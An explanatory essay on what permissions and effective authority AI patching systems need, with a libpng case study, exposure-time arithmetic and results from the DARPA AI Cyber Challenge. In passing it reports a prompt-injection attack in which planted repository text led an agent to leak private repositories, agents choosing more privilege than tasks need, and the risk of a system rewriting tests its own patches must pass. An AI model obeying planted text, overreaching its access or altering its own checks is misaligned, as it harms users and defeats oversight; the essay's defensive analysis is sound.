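# Write access and authority for AI systems that patch software

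## From a discovered flaw to a running fix: the steps and the permissions

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to steal data, crash a program or take over a machine, and a patch is the change to the code that removes it. Until recently, people wrote nearly all patches. AI systems now find flaws, write patches and test them, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each built tools to do this. A *patching system* is an AI model that finds or receives software flaws and writes fixes for them, using tools, a test environment and instructions. Some patching systems are allowed only to suggest a change to the people who maintain the software. Others are allowed to add the change to the code, publish it, or install it on running machines. How much an organisation should allow depends on what each step from discovery to repair requires. One flaw from the winter of 2025–26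 went through all of these steps.

### One flaw in an image library

Chrome, Firefox and many other programs read PNG images with libpng, a free library of reusable code. The security company AISLE found an out-of-bounds read in libpng with an AI tool that inspects changes to source code. Under certain conditions, libpng read data past the end of a block of memory.

The cause was that libpng used the wrong length when copying rows of pixels. A program that loads an image gives libpng a *row stride*, the distance in bytes from the start of one row of pixels to the start of the next. The stride can exceed the length of the row because some programs pad their rows to a round number of bytes. One libpng function unpacked each row into a temporary buffer exactly as long as the pixel data, then used the stride as the length when copying the row out. If a row held 100 bytes of pixels and the program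 padded it to 112, libpng copied 112 bytes out of a 100-byte buffer. The last 12 came from neighbouring memory and landed in the program's image buffer, from which they could leak if the program passed that buffer on. A program that stores its rows from the bottom up uses a negative stride, which the code turned into an enormous positive length, and the program usually crashed. In *libpng 1.6.54*, the library's maintainer, Truta (2026), rated the severity 6.1 out of 10 and noted that programs with the default stride were safe.

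Finding the flaw required only the public source code. AISLE had re-created libpng's past changes and run its tool on each to see whether it would have caught known flaws. The tool also flagged this unknown one, in a change of 19 November 2025 that reworked the fix for an earlier memory error. Reproducing a flaw requires a *proof of vulnerability*, an input that triggers the flaw and so shows that it is real. For libpng this was a specially made PNG file, opened by a program with a padded stride. The two-line fix copies only the true width of the row and uses the stride only to find where the next row starts.

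Checking a fix means rerunning the proof of vulnerability and running the project's own tests. *SoK* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 64 automated repair tools, calls a patch that passes these checks "plausible", since the tests may be too few to show whether the flaw is gone. A *correct* patch removes the flaw on every path, adds no new flaw and leaves intended behaviour unchanged. The November rework was not correct, because it introduced the over-read.

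So far, nothing in libpng has changed. A project keeps its code in a *repository*, which holds the files and the history of every change to them. A *branch* is a separate line of work where developers can edit without affecting anyone else, and the default branch holds the main code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a *pull request* is a proposal to merge one branch into another, which people can discuss before the merge. In *continuous integration*, a code platform automatically builds and tests each proposed change.

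Three AISLE researchers sent libpng a report with a proposed fix on 6 January 2026. The fix entered the repository on 9 January, and version 1.6.54 came out on 12 January. Many Linux users still had to wait, because they get libpng from a distribution such as Ubuntu, which packages the library itself. Ubuntu announced its update on 14 January in *USN-7963-1* (2026). A further Ubuntu notice covered three older releases on 12 February, and Debian's older stable version got the fix that month too, according to LinuxSecurity (2026). Some of these systems ran versions of libpng older than the flaw, but they needed the fix because, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-22695*, anyone who applies the earlier security fix to an old version must also apply this one.

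### What a patching system consists of

An AI patching system has several parts. The model reads code and writes edits. A large project rarely fits into what a model can read at once, so a code search fetches the relevant files. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, lets the system build the program and run a proof of vulnerability without harming anything else, and tests check each attempt. Credentials, the keys or tokens that identify a user to a code platform, determine what the system can do outside the sandbox. Ordinary software called the *harness* connects the parts. The harness does not isolate anything by itself, as OpenAI points out in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026); isolation comes from the environment around it.

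The software company Atlassian patches known vulnerabilities with a pipeline of three programs. A dispatcher collects the tickets before the working day starts and groups those that share a cause. A coding agent edits the repository, runs the full build and test suite, and opens a pull request. After engineers merge and deploy the change, a closer checks that the live build contains it and updates the ticket. In three months one team resolved more than 120 vulnerabilities this way, and 95% of the agent's pull requests were merged without rework. These were routine jobs, mostly moving a package to a version already known to be safe, which is easier than finding the right two lines to change in libpng. Atlassian also sells the product, so it has a commercial interest in these results.

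### Six permissions

A patching system can hold any of six permissions, in rising order:

1. *Read*: view and copy the code.
2. *Propose*: put a change before the project, on a separate branch or in a separate copy, and leave the main code alone.
3. *Merge*: change the main code directly, or accept a pull request into it, including one's own. Programmers call this having commit rights.
4. *Release*: publish a version for others to install.
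5. *Deploy*: install a version on running machines.
6. *Administer*: set the project's rules and decide who holds the other five.

| Step | Lowest permission it needs | What the holder can change |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Read | Nothing in the project |
| Reproduce it | Read | Its own sandbox |
| Write the fix | Read | Its own copy of the code |
| Check the fix | Read | Its own copy of the code |
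| Propose it | Propose | A separate branch or copy, and the text that reviewers see; the proposed code may also run on the project's test machines |
| Merge it | Merge | The main code, from which later versions grow |
| Release it | Release | The version that users and distributions download |
| Install it | Deploy | The software on the machines concerned |
| None | Administer | The rules for merging, and everyone's permissions |

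Half of the steps need only read access, so a system can develop and test fixes without write access. Entrants in the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, did this.

Code platforms group these permissions into roles. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five, from Read through Triage, Write and Maintain to Admin. A user with the Read role can already send a pull request from a fork, a separate copy of the repository. The Write role allows merging, but also creating releases, publishing packages, editing the workflows that run the automatic tests, and managing the secret keys that those workflows use. An organisation that gives a patching system the Write role so that it can merge therefore also lets it publish releases and rewrite the tests that its own patches must pass, unless the organisation adds finer rules.

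"Write access" covers any right to change a repository, from adding a separate branch to altering the main code. Atlassian's coding agent has a credential that lets it write to the repository, which it needs to create its branch. Branch protections (rules that restrict changes to chosen branches) and required reviews keep its work out of the main code until an engineer accepts it.

### Permission and authority

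A list of a system's permissions does not show everything the system can do. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), the computer scientists Mark Miller and Jonathan Shapiro distinguished permissions from authority. A program's permissions determine what it may do to the objects it can reach directly. Its *authority* covers every effect it can cause, including effects that come about through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a file of account data and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text. Bob therefore has the authority to read the file without having permission to read it. His authority depends partly on the arrangement of permissions (Alice may read the file and may talk to Bob) and partly on how Alice behaves, so nobody could discover it from Bob's permissions alone.

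Miller and Shapiro worked on capability security, in which a program can reach only the objects it has been given references to. They also showed how an analyst can bound authority by assuming that every program on the path does the worst its permissions allow, then checking whether the effect could occur. If it could not, the answer is a reliable "no". Otherwise the answer is "maybe", which the analyst can narrow by learning how the programs in between actually behave. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later formally defined these ideas in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

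For a patching system, Alice is often an automatic rule. Dependabot is GitHub's bot that opens pull requests to update the outside packages a project relies on. GitHub publishes sample workflows that approve the bot's pull requests automatically, and others that merge them when they contain a patch-level update (the smallest kind, below major and minor) to a chosen package. According to GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request*, the merge happens once all required reviews and checks have passed. If a project uses both workflows and requires one approval and a set of tests, any update of the chosen kind that passes the tests reaches the main code, even though the bot has permission only to propose changes.

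If an AI patching system replaces the bot and the rule covers every patch it writes, the system has merge authority in effect, even though no credential has changed. If the project also publishes a release whenever its main code changes, and customers' machines install releases automatically, the system also has the authority to alter those machines.

OpenAI's practical measure for this is the *maximum completed effect*, the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. Its example is a coding agent that fixes a parser bug and may open a draft pull request but not merge it. The maximum completed effect is a bad proposal if a human reviews the pull request, but if a rule merges it automatically, the effect is bad code in the product, unless the tests count as an independent decision, which depends on whether the agent can change them.

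Reviewers can also be a channel of influence. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, notes that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access. Parisel's model draws an arrow from one agent to another when the first can write something that the second reads, or when the two can exchange messages, provided that their combined reach exceeds a threshold set by the organisation. The first agent's exposure then includes the actions of every agent that can be reached by following the arrows. A pull request reviewed by a second AI fits this pattern. The model gives a cautious upper bound, like Miller and Shapiro's "maybe", and Parisel does not claim that every arrow amounts to control.

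### Least privilege

The usual answer to these problems is the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. This also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. The paper pairs this principle with *separation of privilege*, as in a lock that needs two keys. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Requiring a reviewer's approval for a pull request applies the same principle, but a workflow that automatically approves whatever the bot proposes removes that protection.

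Miller and Shapiro found it unclear whether the principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority, which they considered enormously different. They also showed that the least privilege a job needs depends on how the job is designed. To copy a file, the Unix command `cp` takes two file names and opens the files itself, so it needs the user's rights over every file the user might name. The command `cat` can do the same job with two files that the user's shell has already opened, and it needs no other access. A patching system can work like `cat`, receiving a copy of a single repository and returning a patch, or like `cp`, receiving an engineer's access token and looking for what it needs.

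The second design is common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives figures for an assistant connected to GitHub through one older kind of access token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach, but it needs only two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues.

Excess permissions predate AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. But an ordinary workflow does the same thing on every run, so its owner could trim its permissions once. An agent chooses its own actions, so the permissions it needs differ from task to task and can change midway, such as when a failing build is caused by a problem in another repository. An operator who grants enough permissions for every task gives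 the agent more than any one task needs. If the operator instead grants few permissions and makes the agent ask for more, people soon stop weighing the requests; users of one coding agent approved 93% of them. Agents also choose excess privilege themselves. In a test of 11 agents on 544 scenarios, six picked a tool with more privilege than the job needed in over 30% of cases.

One solution is to set permissions per task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that organisations settled for role-based permissions only because nobody could reissue a person's access for every assignment. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the task. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a task description can be ambiguous, and a manipulated one may call for more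 access than anyone intended.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a privilege budget instead. Their agent starts with a small baseline of privileges and draws on the budget for anything more, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Requests use more of the budget as the agent nears a forbidden combination of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel through which it can send data out or change things. The multiplier is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of that combination present in the session, so it is 1.5 with one of the three elements present and 3 with two. A component outside the model refuses the third. It is still unclear how well this works in practice.

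Permissions are easier to set for patching than for most agent work because the steps come in a known order. Nobody can predict which files a fix will change, but an operator knows that writing it won't require permission to merge or release, and can withhold both permissions from the program that writes it. Read access is harder to limit because the cause of a flaw may be far from where it shows up, and broad read access is riskier than it looks in the table above. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which text planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

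## Which delays more authority would remove

An operator who withholds merge permission from a patching system makes every patch wait for a person, and the flaw stays open in the meantime. The main argument for giving these systems more authority is that the wait has become too dangerous. It has four steps:

1. AI finds flaws much faster than people did.
2. Attackers use AI too, and exploit flaws sooner.
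3. The slowest steps left between finding a flaw and fixing it are the ones people do.
4. Patching systems should therefore do those steps without people.

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), an announcement of security tools, makes most of this argument. It says the bottleneck has moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them, but OpenAI still leaves users to choose which changes to apply.

### How fast flaws come to light

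The CVE program gives a public number to each known vulnerability. *Handling Your First GHSA*, Alpha-Omega's guide for volunteer maintainers, counts 88,601 CVE records published in 2026 by 29 October, 125.3% more than by the same date in 2025. The count also rises when more people look for flaws and file what they find. The rclone project, which makes a program for copying files to cloud storage, received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years, then more than 40 in one month of 2026. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate by Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, that about 75% of them contained something worth looking at.

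AI has also sped up the expert's part of the search. In *Introducing Patch the Planet*, the security company Trail of Bits describes giving OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber model a single goal, to find remotely exploitable bugs in a heavily reviewed C library. In under a day, the model built a fuzzing lab, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its specialists would have needed two to three weeks. The company is a partner of OpenAI, but its estimate is consistent with the flood of reports.

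### How fast attackers use a fix

A published patch helps attackers as well as users, because anyone can compare the code before and after it to see which lines were wrong. In November 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had automated this comparison with no person involved. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes the software, called exploit_agent, which was found on an exposed server. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement, drafted an exploit (a working attack) for any likely flaw, and ran it automatically. Two months earlier Google had said that it had not seen fully autonomous attacks of this kind. The server also held victims' data, but some of it may have been obtained in other ways, since the server also contained scripts for guessing passwords.

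Riley doesn't say how long exploit_agent took, but times are available for other cases. The shortest comes from Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. Within about ten minutes after a security fix was posted for discussion, a website began receiving probes for that type of flaw. A release would normally have followed in a week or two. The probes are evidence of attempts, but not of a successful attack. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports a researcher's working exploit, which shows that such an attack is possible but had no victims.

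Within a day of the disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers, researchers had used language models to write working exploits. Four days after disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise tracked a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations and that it believes relied on language models. Attackers were exploiting both flaws before disclosure, so faster patching could not have protected the first victims.

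Maintainers have traditionally protected users by keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready, which is called an embargo. Commonly, the finder reports the flaw privately and gives the vendor up to 90 days to fix it. This assumes, among other things, that nobody else has found the flaw. The Decoder reports that the security researcher Himanshu Anand thinks that assumption no longer holds. Madhavapeddy, quoted in Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), used AI agents to find an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the public patch existed. He wants projects to patch and release faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

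Some maintainers have gone further. A message on a security mailing list, Openwall (2026), describes giving up embargoes for any flaw found with a language model, on the assumption that others can easily find it too. It lists the Linux kernel and three DNS servers (programs that translate internet names into addresses) as projects that seem to agree. Stanley (2026) had objected on the same list a few weeks earlier that public AI services are slow and expensive, so the assumption amounts to saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw. Stanley still advises colleagues to use embargoes only when necessary. The disagreement matters for merge permission because a slow private review does little harm if the flaw stays secret, and much more if it does not.

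### Where the human time goes

Patch the Planet, which OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched in June 2026, pairs security engineers with the volunteers who maintain widely used free software. In its first week the engineers worked on 19 projects, found hundreds of bugs, opened 64 pull requests and filed 51 issue reports. Maintainers merged 37 of the pull requests (58%) and closed 19 of the issues with a fix. Many of the pull requests added tests, scanning tools or features, so the 58% is not a success rate for security patches. The count also leaves out most private reports.

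People can patch software quickly. In one case that week, the engineers privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web programs. Its maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours, seven of them in a five-hour window.

Trail of Bits concluded that finding bugs is now the easy part. It lists the work that remains: confirming that a finding is real, rating its severity, writing a patch that a maintainer will accept, hardening the surrounding code and coordinating disclosure. Merge permission would remove only the wait for a maintainer to accept the patch.

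Microsoft and GitHub ran into the same difficulty with MDASH, Microsoft's system for finding flaws. It has more than 100 specialised agents, some of which flag suspicious code while others try to refute the findings; a finding that survives gains credibility (Microsoft, *Defense at AI speed*, 2026). In the pilot, scans of six free software projects produced thousands of raw findings, which people and software reduced to 99 private reports (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026). According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), GitHub staff removed duplicates, then seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each flaw by hand and drafted a fix, spending about two days on each project.

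By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached a release. Merge permission could speed up work only on the 44 flaws without a fix, not the 41 that were fixed but unreleased. These figures are a snapshot, and some of the reports may have been only days old.

A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the pilot, attributed the problem to maintainers' limited time. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before work on the fix could start. A three-day review is therefore probably mostly waiting for someone to be free. Projects can shorten that wait by letting the patching system merge patches, by finding more reviewers, or by sending reviewers reports that need less checking, as the pilot did.

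Volunteers also need time off. The OpenJS Foundation, which assigns CVE numbers for many JavaScript projects, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026, according to *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026). Staff kept watch for emergencies, and none came. More permissions in rclone's repository would not shorten its wait for CVE numbers, because GitHub assigns them. Craig-Wood used to wait two or three days for a number and now waits three to four weeks, so rclone's new versions go out with "CVE-PENDING" in the list of changes.

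### Adding up the hours

The time to protection is the sum of the times for each step:

T = find + write + check + review + release + install

The hours below are illustrative. One case is software that users install on their own machines, and the other is an online service whose operator runs all the machines.

| Step | Shipped software | Online service | Permission that lets the system skip the wait |
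|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 2 | 2 | None needed beyond read |
| Write | 1 | 1 | None needed beyond read |
| Check | 3 | 3 | None needed beyond read |
| Review | 72 | 72 | Merge |
| Release | 48 | 0 | Release |
| Install | 336 | 1 | Deploy |
| **Total** | **462** | **79** | |

Removing review would cut the time to protect the online service from 79 hours to 7, or by 91%. For shipped software, it would cut the time from 462 hours to 390, or by 16%, and removing the release delay as well would bring the reduction to 26%. Installation takes 73% of the total for shipped software, so halving it would save 168 hours, more than twice as much as removing review. Faster models would hardly matter in either case. If finding, writing and checking took no time, shipped software would be protected only 6 hours sooner, out of 462.

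The libpng flaw followed roughly the same pattern. An instant merge would have saved 3 of the 8 days between AISLE's report and Ubuntu's first update, and 3 of the 37 days that the older Ubuntu releases waited. Neither count includes the time users took to install the updates.

The sum starts when a defender finds the flaw, but attackers who work from patches, like the operator of exploit_agent, start when the fix becomes public. Suppose that the project reviews the fix to shipped software in private, and that attacks begin four days after the merge, the interval GreyNoise saw for PaperCut. With review, the merge comes at hour 78, the attack at hour 174 and installation at hour 462, so users are exposed for 288 hours. Without review, all three come 72 hours earlier, and users are still exposed for 288 hours. Skipping review helps users only against an attacker who finds the flaw independently,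 and how likely that is depends on who is right in the dispute about embargoes. If the project reviews the fix in public, attackers can start work before the review does, and every hour of review adds to the exposure.

For the online service, private review of the company's own code gives attackers who read patches almost nothing, because the fix is running an hour after the merge. But when the service uses someone else's library and that library's maintainers publish a security fix, the flaw is public before the company's review begins. With exploits available within a day, an update that waits 72 hours for approval comes too late, while one that merges as soon as the tests pass has a good chance of arriving in time. Most of the work in Atlassian's pipeline was updates of this kind, and engineers still approved each one.

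Which permission is worth granting depends on where the delay occurs. For an online service, that is permission to merge, especially updates to outside libraries. For shipped software, merge permission removes a small part of the delay, and the larger part comes from release and installation. A project can let its patching system release updates, but the owners of the machines running the software have to agree to automatic updates.

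### When a faster fix is worse

Releasing a wrong fix quickly can leave users worse off than waiting for a correct one. The flaw AISLE found in libpng came from a change that reworked an earlier security fix. Even a correct patch can reach users alongside a faulty change. Netty 4.2.11 correctly fixed two high-severity vulnerabilities but also included a separate, faulty change to how the library checks memory bounds. Netty (2026) announced a replacement the same day. AI-written changes add to this risk, since maintainers would reject many that pass automatic tests, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

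The reply is that waiting also does damage. The organisations that fell to the PaperCut campaign were running software with a publicly known flaw. Comparing the two costs takes only a few quantities. Let *h* be the chance per hour that an attacker hits the unpatched system, *R* the hours of review and *L* the loss from an attack. Let *p* be the chance that the patch is wrong, *c* the share of wrong patches that review catches and *W* the loss from a wrong one. Skipping review is then worthwhile, roughly, when

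*h × R × L > p × c × W*

Suppose one patch in ten is wrong, a 72-hour review catches half of the wrong ones, and an attack does as much harm as a wrong patch. Review then prevents harm in 5% of cases. If the chance of attack is one in a thousand per hour, waiting leads to an attack in about 7% of cases, so the operator should skip review. If the chance is one in ten thousand per hour, waiting leads to an attack in about 0.7% of cases, so the operator should keep review. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one rule for all patches will be wrong for some of them. A flaw under active attack and a flaw that only its finder knows about can justify opposite decisions in the same project.

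*W* also differs between the two kinds of software. The operator of an online service can undo a bad patch in about an hour. A bad patch to shipped software has to be replaced on every machine, which takes another two weeks in the example. Skipping review is therefore more attractive for an online service, because it saves more time and mistakes can be reversed faster. Faster reversal does not help when a bad patch opens a new hole without breaking anything, because nobody knows to undo it.

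## Writing fixes without write access: the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

Whether an operator can safely skip review depends largely on how often AI-written patches are wrong. The largest public test so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2023 to 2025. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, each with a *cyber reasoning system* that had to find flaws as well as patch them. The seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help and could not change any real project.

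### Autonomy on copies of real projects

The scored round opened on 26 June 2025. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the organisers cut off each team's access to the cloud account running its system at the start of the round. Their server then sent out the challenges, and each system worked on them without its team's help. Each system could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial language models. If a system crashed, its team could not log in and restart it.

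Each challenge was a copy of a real open-source project in C or Java, such as the network analyser Wireshark or the PDF library PDFBox. The organisers wrote most of the flaws, modelling them on old ones, so that a language model could not recall a published fix. According to *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a post by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, the organisers added a new protocol handler to their copy of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. DARPA kept the planted flaws out of the projects' public code.

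Zhang, Park, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, using the organisers' data and the finalists' code. Several of them belonged to Team Atlanta, which won, and others helped run the contest. Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored challenges containing 63 planted flaws. In 16 of the challenges, a system had 12 hours to search an entire project, as if its developers were about to release it. In the other 32, it had six hours to examine one change, as if someone had just merged a pull request.

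The systems could reach the organisers' server, approved language models and whatever downloads they needed to build the software, but nothing else on the internet. Each system submitted its patches as lists of changed lines, and the server applied each patch to a clean copy of the challenge, built the program and ran the functional tests. In terms of the six permissions, each system could read a copy and propose changes to the contest's server. It had no branch in the real project's repository and did not have to persuade reviewers. It could start machines and spend money as it chose within its own cloud account, so it had a lot of autonomy but almost no permission over anyone else's software.

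### How the points worked

A patch earned 6 × τ points and a proof of vulnerability 2 × τ, where τ fell steadily with time:

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

An immediate patch earned 6 points and a last-minute one 3, while a proof earned between 1 and 2. Systems could also earn up to 1 point for judging whether a warning from another analysis tool was correct. Linking a patch, a proof and a warning about the same flaw earned up to 7 more points, and linking them wrongly lost up to 7.

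DARPA then multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy factor, 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of counted submissions that were accurate. With *r* at 0.9, the factor is almost exactly 1. At 0.5 it is 0.94, and at 0.4 it is 0.87.

A system that finds and patches one flaw halfway through a challenge earns 1.5 points for the proof, 4.5 for the patch and 3 for linking them, or 9 in total. If it also sends three wrong patches, half of its six submissions are accurate, and the score falls to 8.4. That reduction is less than a fifth of what one more correct patch would have earned at that moment. The penalty was low because a wrong patch in the competition could do no damage. A wrong patch does much more harm to a maintainer whose users install it. DARPA also ignored patches that built but failed the functional tests when it calculated accuracy, since developers routinely revise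 a change after a failed test.

DARPA was stricter about what counted as a fix. A patch had to stop every known proof for the flaw, including those written by rival teams and the organisers. A single project rarely has seven independent systems producing inputs to test a patch against. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Team Atlanta's patching agents, reports that the organisers also validated patches by hand after the contest.

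DARPA's rules also barred systems from editing the tests and from using "Superman defenses", unrealistic patches that hide a flaw. DARPA's example was a patch for a double free, in which a program frees the same block of memory twice. Deleting every call that frees memory stops the crash, but the program then never frees any memory.

### Five steps from crash to patch

The seven systems differed greatly in design, but all of them wrote patches in roughly the same order:

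1. *Find the root cause.* Four teams built a separate component to look for it, and the others left this to the model that wrote the patch.
2. *Generate a patch.* A language model wrote it from the crash report and from code that it looked up in the project.
3. *Validate it.* The system built the patched program and reran the proof of vulnerability. All but one system also ran the project's tests. After a failure, the model tried again.
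4. *Remove duplicates.* Many proofs can trigger one flaw, so four systems calculated the smallest set of patches that stopped all the proofs they had.
5. *Submit.* Most systems sent a patch as soon as it was ready. Shellphish, an academic team, waited at least an hour in case a better set emerged.

Team Atlanta ran eight different patching agents and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed. Trail of Bits, which came second, split the job among four agents working in sequence, one of which analysed failures and advised the others.

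Three systems also patched suspected flaws without a proof of vulnerability. This was riskier, so they limited the number of these patches and delayed submitting them. Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes and submitted them only if its other patches had been succeeding, while Lacrosse's waited until half an hour before the deadline. Systems sometimes fixed real flaws without proof. In the network proxy shadowsocks, the organisers had planted the same memory error at five places in one large function. Three systems fixed instances they had no proof for, because a patch for one instance also covered the others.

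### What the systems found and fixed

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). One passage describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but 43 out of 54 would be 80%. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the total to 63. The breakdown by Zhang and colleagues also adds up to 43 patched flaws.

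Sources differ on how many real flaws, as opposed to planted ones, the systems found. When DARPA named the winners on 8 August 2025, it announced 18 real flaws and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later used the full competition database and counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. Their list includes three integer overflows in shadowsocks and several stack overflows in PDFBox. The total depends on when similar crashes are counted as one flaw. That and the extra time for analysis probably explain part of the difference.

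Costs are also hard to compare. DARPA put the average at about $152 per task. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, the seven teams spent a total of about $355,500, or roughly $1,060 per team for each scored challenge. That is about seven times DARPA's figure, so one of the two may include an extra division by the number of teams.

| Team | Final score | Patches counted | Accurate patches |
|---|---|---|---|
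| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 33.3% |

Across all seven teams, 99 of the 202 counted patches (49%) were accurate. Most of the failures came from Theori and Fuzzing Brain, which submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause was strategy, such as generating patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Without the accuracy penalty, Theori would have scored 16.3 points more and finished second. It still finished well ahead of Shellphish, whose 11 patches were all accurate.

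An operator choosing a system that will merge its own patches might rank Shellphish above Team Atlanta. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, and it submitted few patches. Team Atlanta fixed nearly three times as many flaws, but with merge permission it would also have put six faulty or redundant changes into the main code.

Reliability affected the scores more than skill at patching did. Trail of Bits and Theori largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because one Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central machine ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code, and Team Atlanta's system silently failed on every challenge from one Java library. These failures only lowered scores, but an operator who lets a system run unattended on real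 software needs some way to notice them.

### Patches that passed every automatic check

To judge how hard the planted flaws were, Zhang and colleagues gave all 63 to two simpler tools, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval. Claude Code is Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. MultiRetrieval, one of Team Atlanta's eight agents, searches the code, writes a patch and tries again if the patch fails. Both tools used a model from February 2025 and received a working proof of vulnerability and the crash report, so neither had to discover the flaw. Each had three runs per flaw. Two experts read every patch that built, stopped the proof from working and passed the functional tests.

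The experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 passing patches (37.7%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (45.6%) as plausible but incorrect. That left Claude Code with correct fixes for 33 of the 63 flaws and MultiRetrieval with 31.

Some patches treated only the symptom. Several planted flaws in PDFBox made the program loop forever on a malicious file. A common patch capped the number of repetitions, which ends the loop but leaves the cause in place. The cap may also cut off a legitimate file that needs more repetitions.

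Other patches changed what the program does. Commons Compress, a Java library that unpacks archives, had a path traversal flaw, which lets a malicious archive write files outside the destination folder. The correct fix checks where each link in the archive points without changing it. One patch instead rewrote relative links as absolute paths, so moving the whole folder would leave the links pointing to its old location. The functional tests did not cover this.

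A few patches added new bugs. In systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux machines, one patch stopped a crash by removing a call that freed memory, which caused a memory leak. This is a small version of the "Superman defense" that DARPA banned, but the patch passed the automatic checks.

Rejection rates this high strengthen the case for review. In the earlier example, the operator did better to skip a 72-hour review because waiting led to an attack in 7% of cases and only one patch in ten was wrong. At Claude Code's rejection rate of 37.7%, the same review would prevent harm in about 19% of cases, so the operator should keep it. Some of the experts' rejections were for minor faults, which would do less harm than an attack. Stronger models have also appeared since, and Zhang and colleagues describe these models' performance on bug repair as striking.

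Reviewing the patches also cost more than generating them. Model fees were $119.53 for Claude Code's patches and $221.69 for MultiRetrieval's, while checking each set took one person-week, or about 45 minutes per patch assuming a 40-hour week.

The finalists seem to have done better. Zhang and colleagues put the share of incorrect patches from the high-accuracy teams at 16–21%, against 38–46% for the two simpler tools. They note that these teams tested patches against several proofs, kept fuzzing after the patch or had a model criticise its own work. The two ranges are not quite comparable, however, because the finalists chose which flaws to submit patches for. Their figures also cover all counted patches, including some that the server's automatic checks rejected, while the tools' figures cover only patches that passed those checks.

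The finalists also had to find the flaws first, and they patched 16 that neither tool could. But every finalist missed the same nine flaws that at least one tool could patch. Team Atlanta's system had a 30-minute limit for each flaw, and in one Wireshark case, building the program used up most of that time.

### Taking the systems to real maintainers

People reported the real flaws found in the final to the projects. Kudu Dynamics, the company that ran the contest for DARPA, worked with two open-source security organisations to contact each maintainer privately. They sent the proof of vulnerability and advice on a fix, under the usual 90-day embargo. Maintainers had already found and patched one of the flaws on their own.

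DARPA then set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on software that matters to critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reports that each team could earn up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project. DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and monitored how they dealt with maintainers. When the programme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Linux, Android and the database engine SQLite, and DARPA had paid out $830,000. The count of vulnerabilities does not show what share of the systems' patches maintainers accepted.

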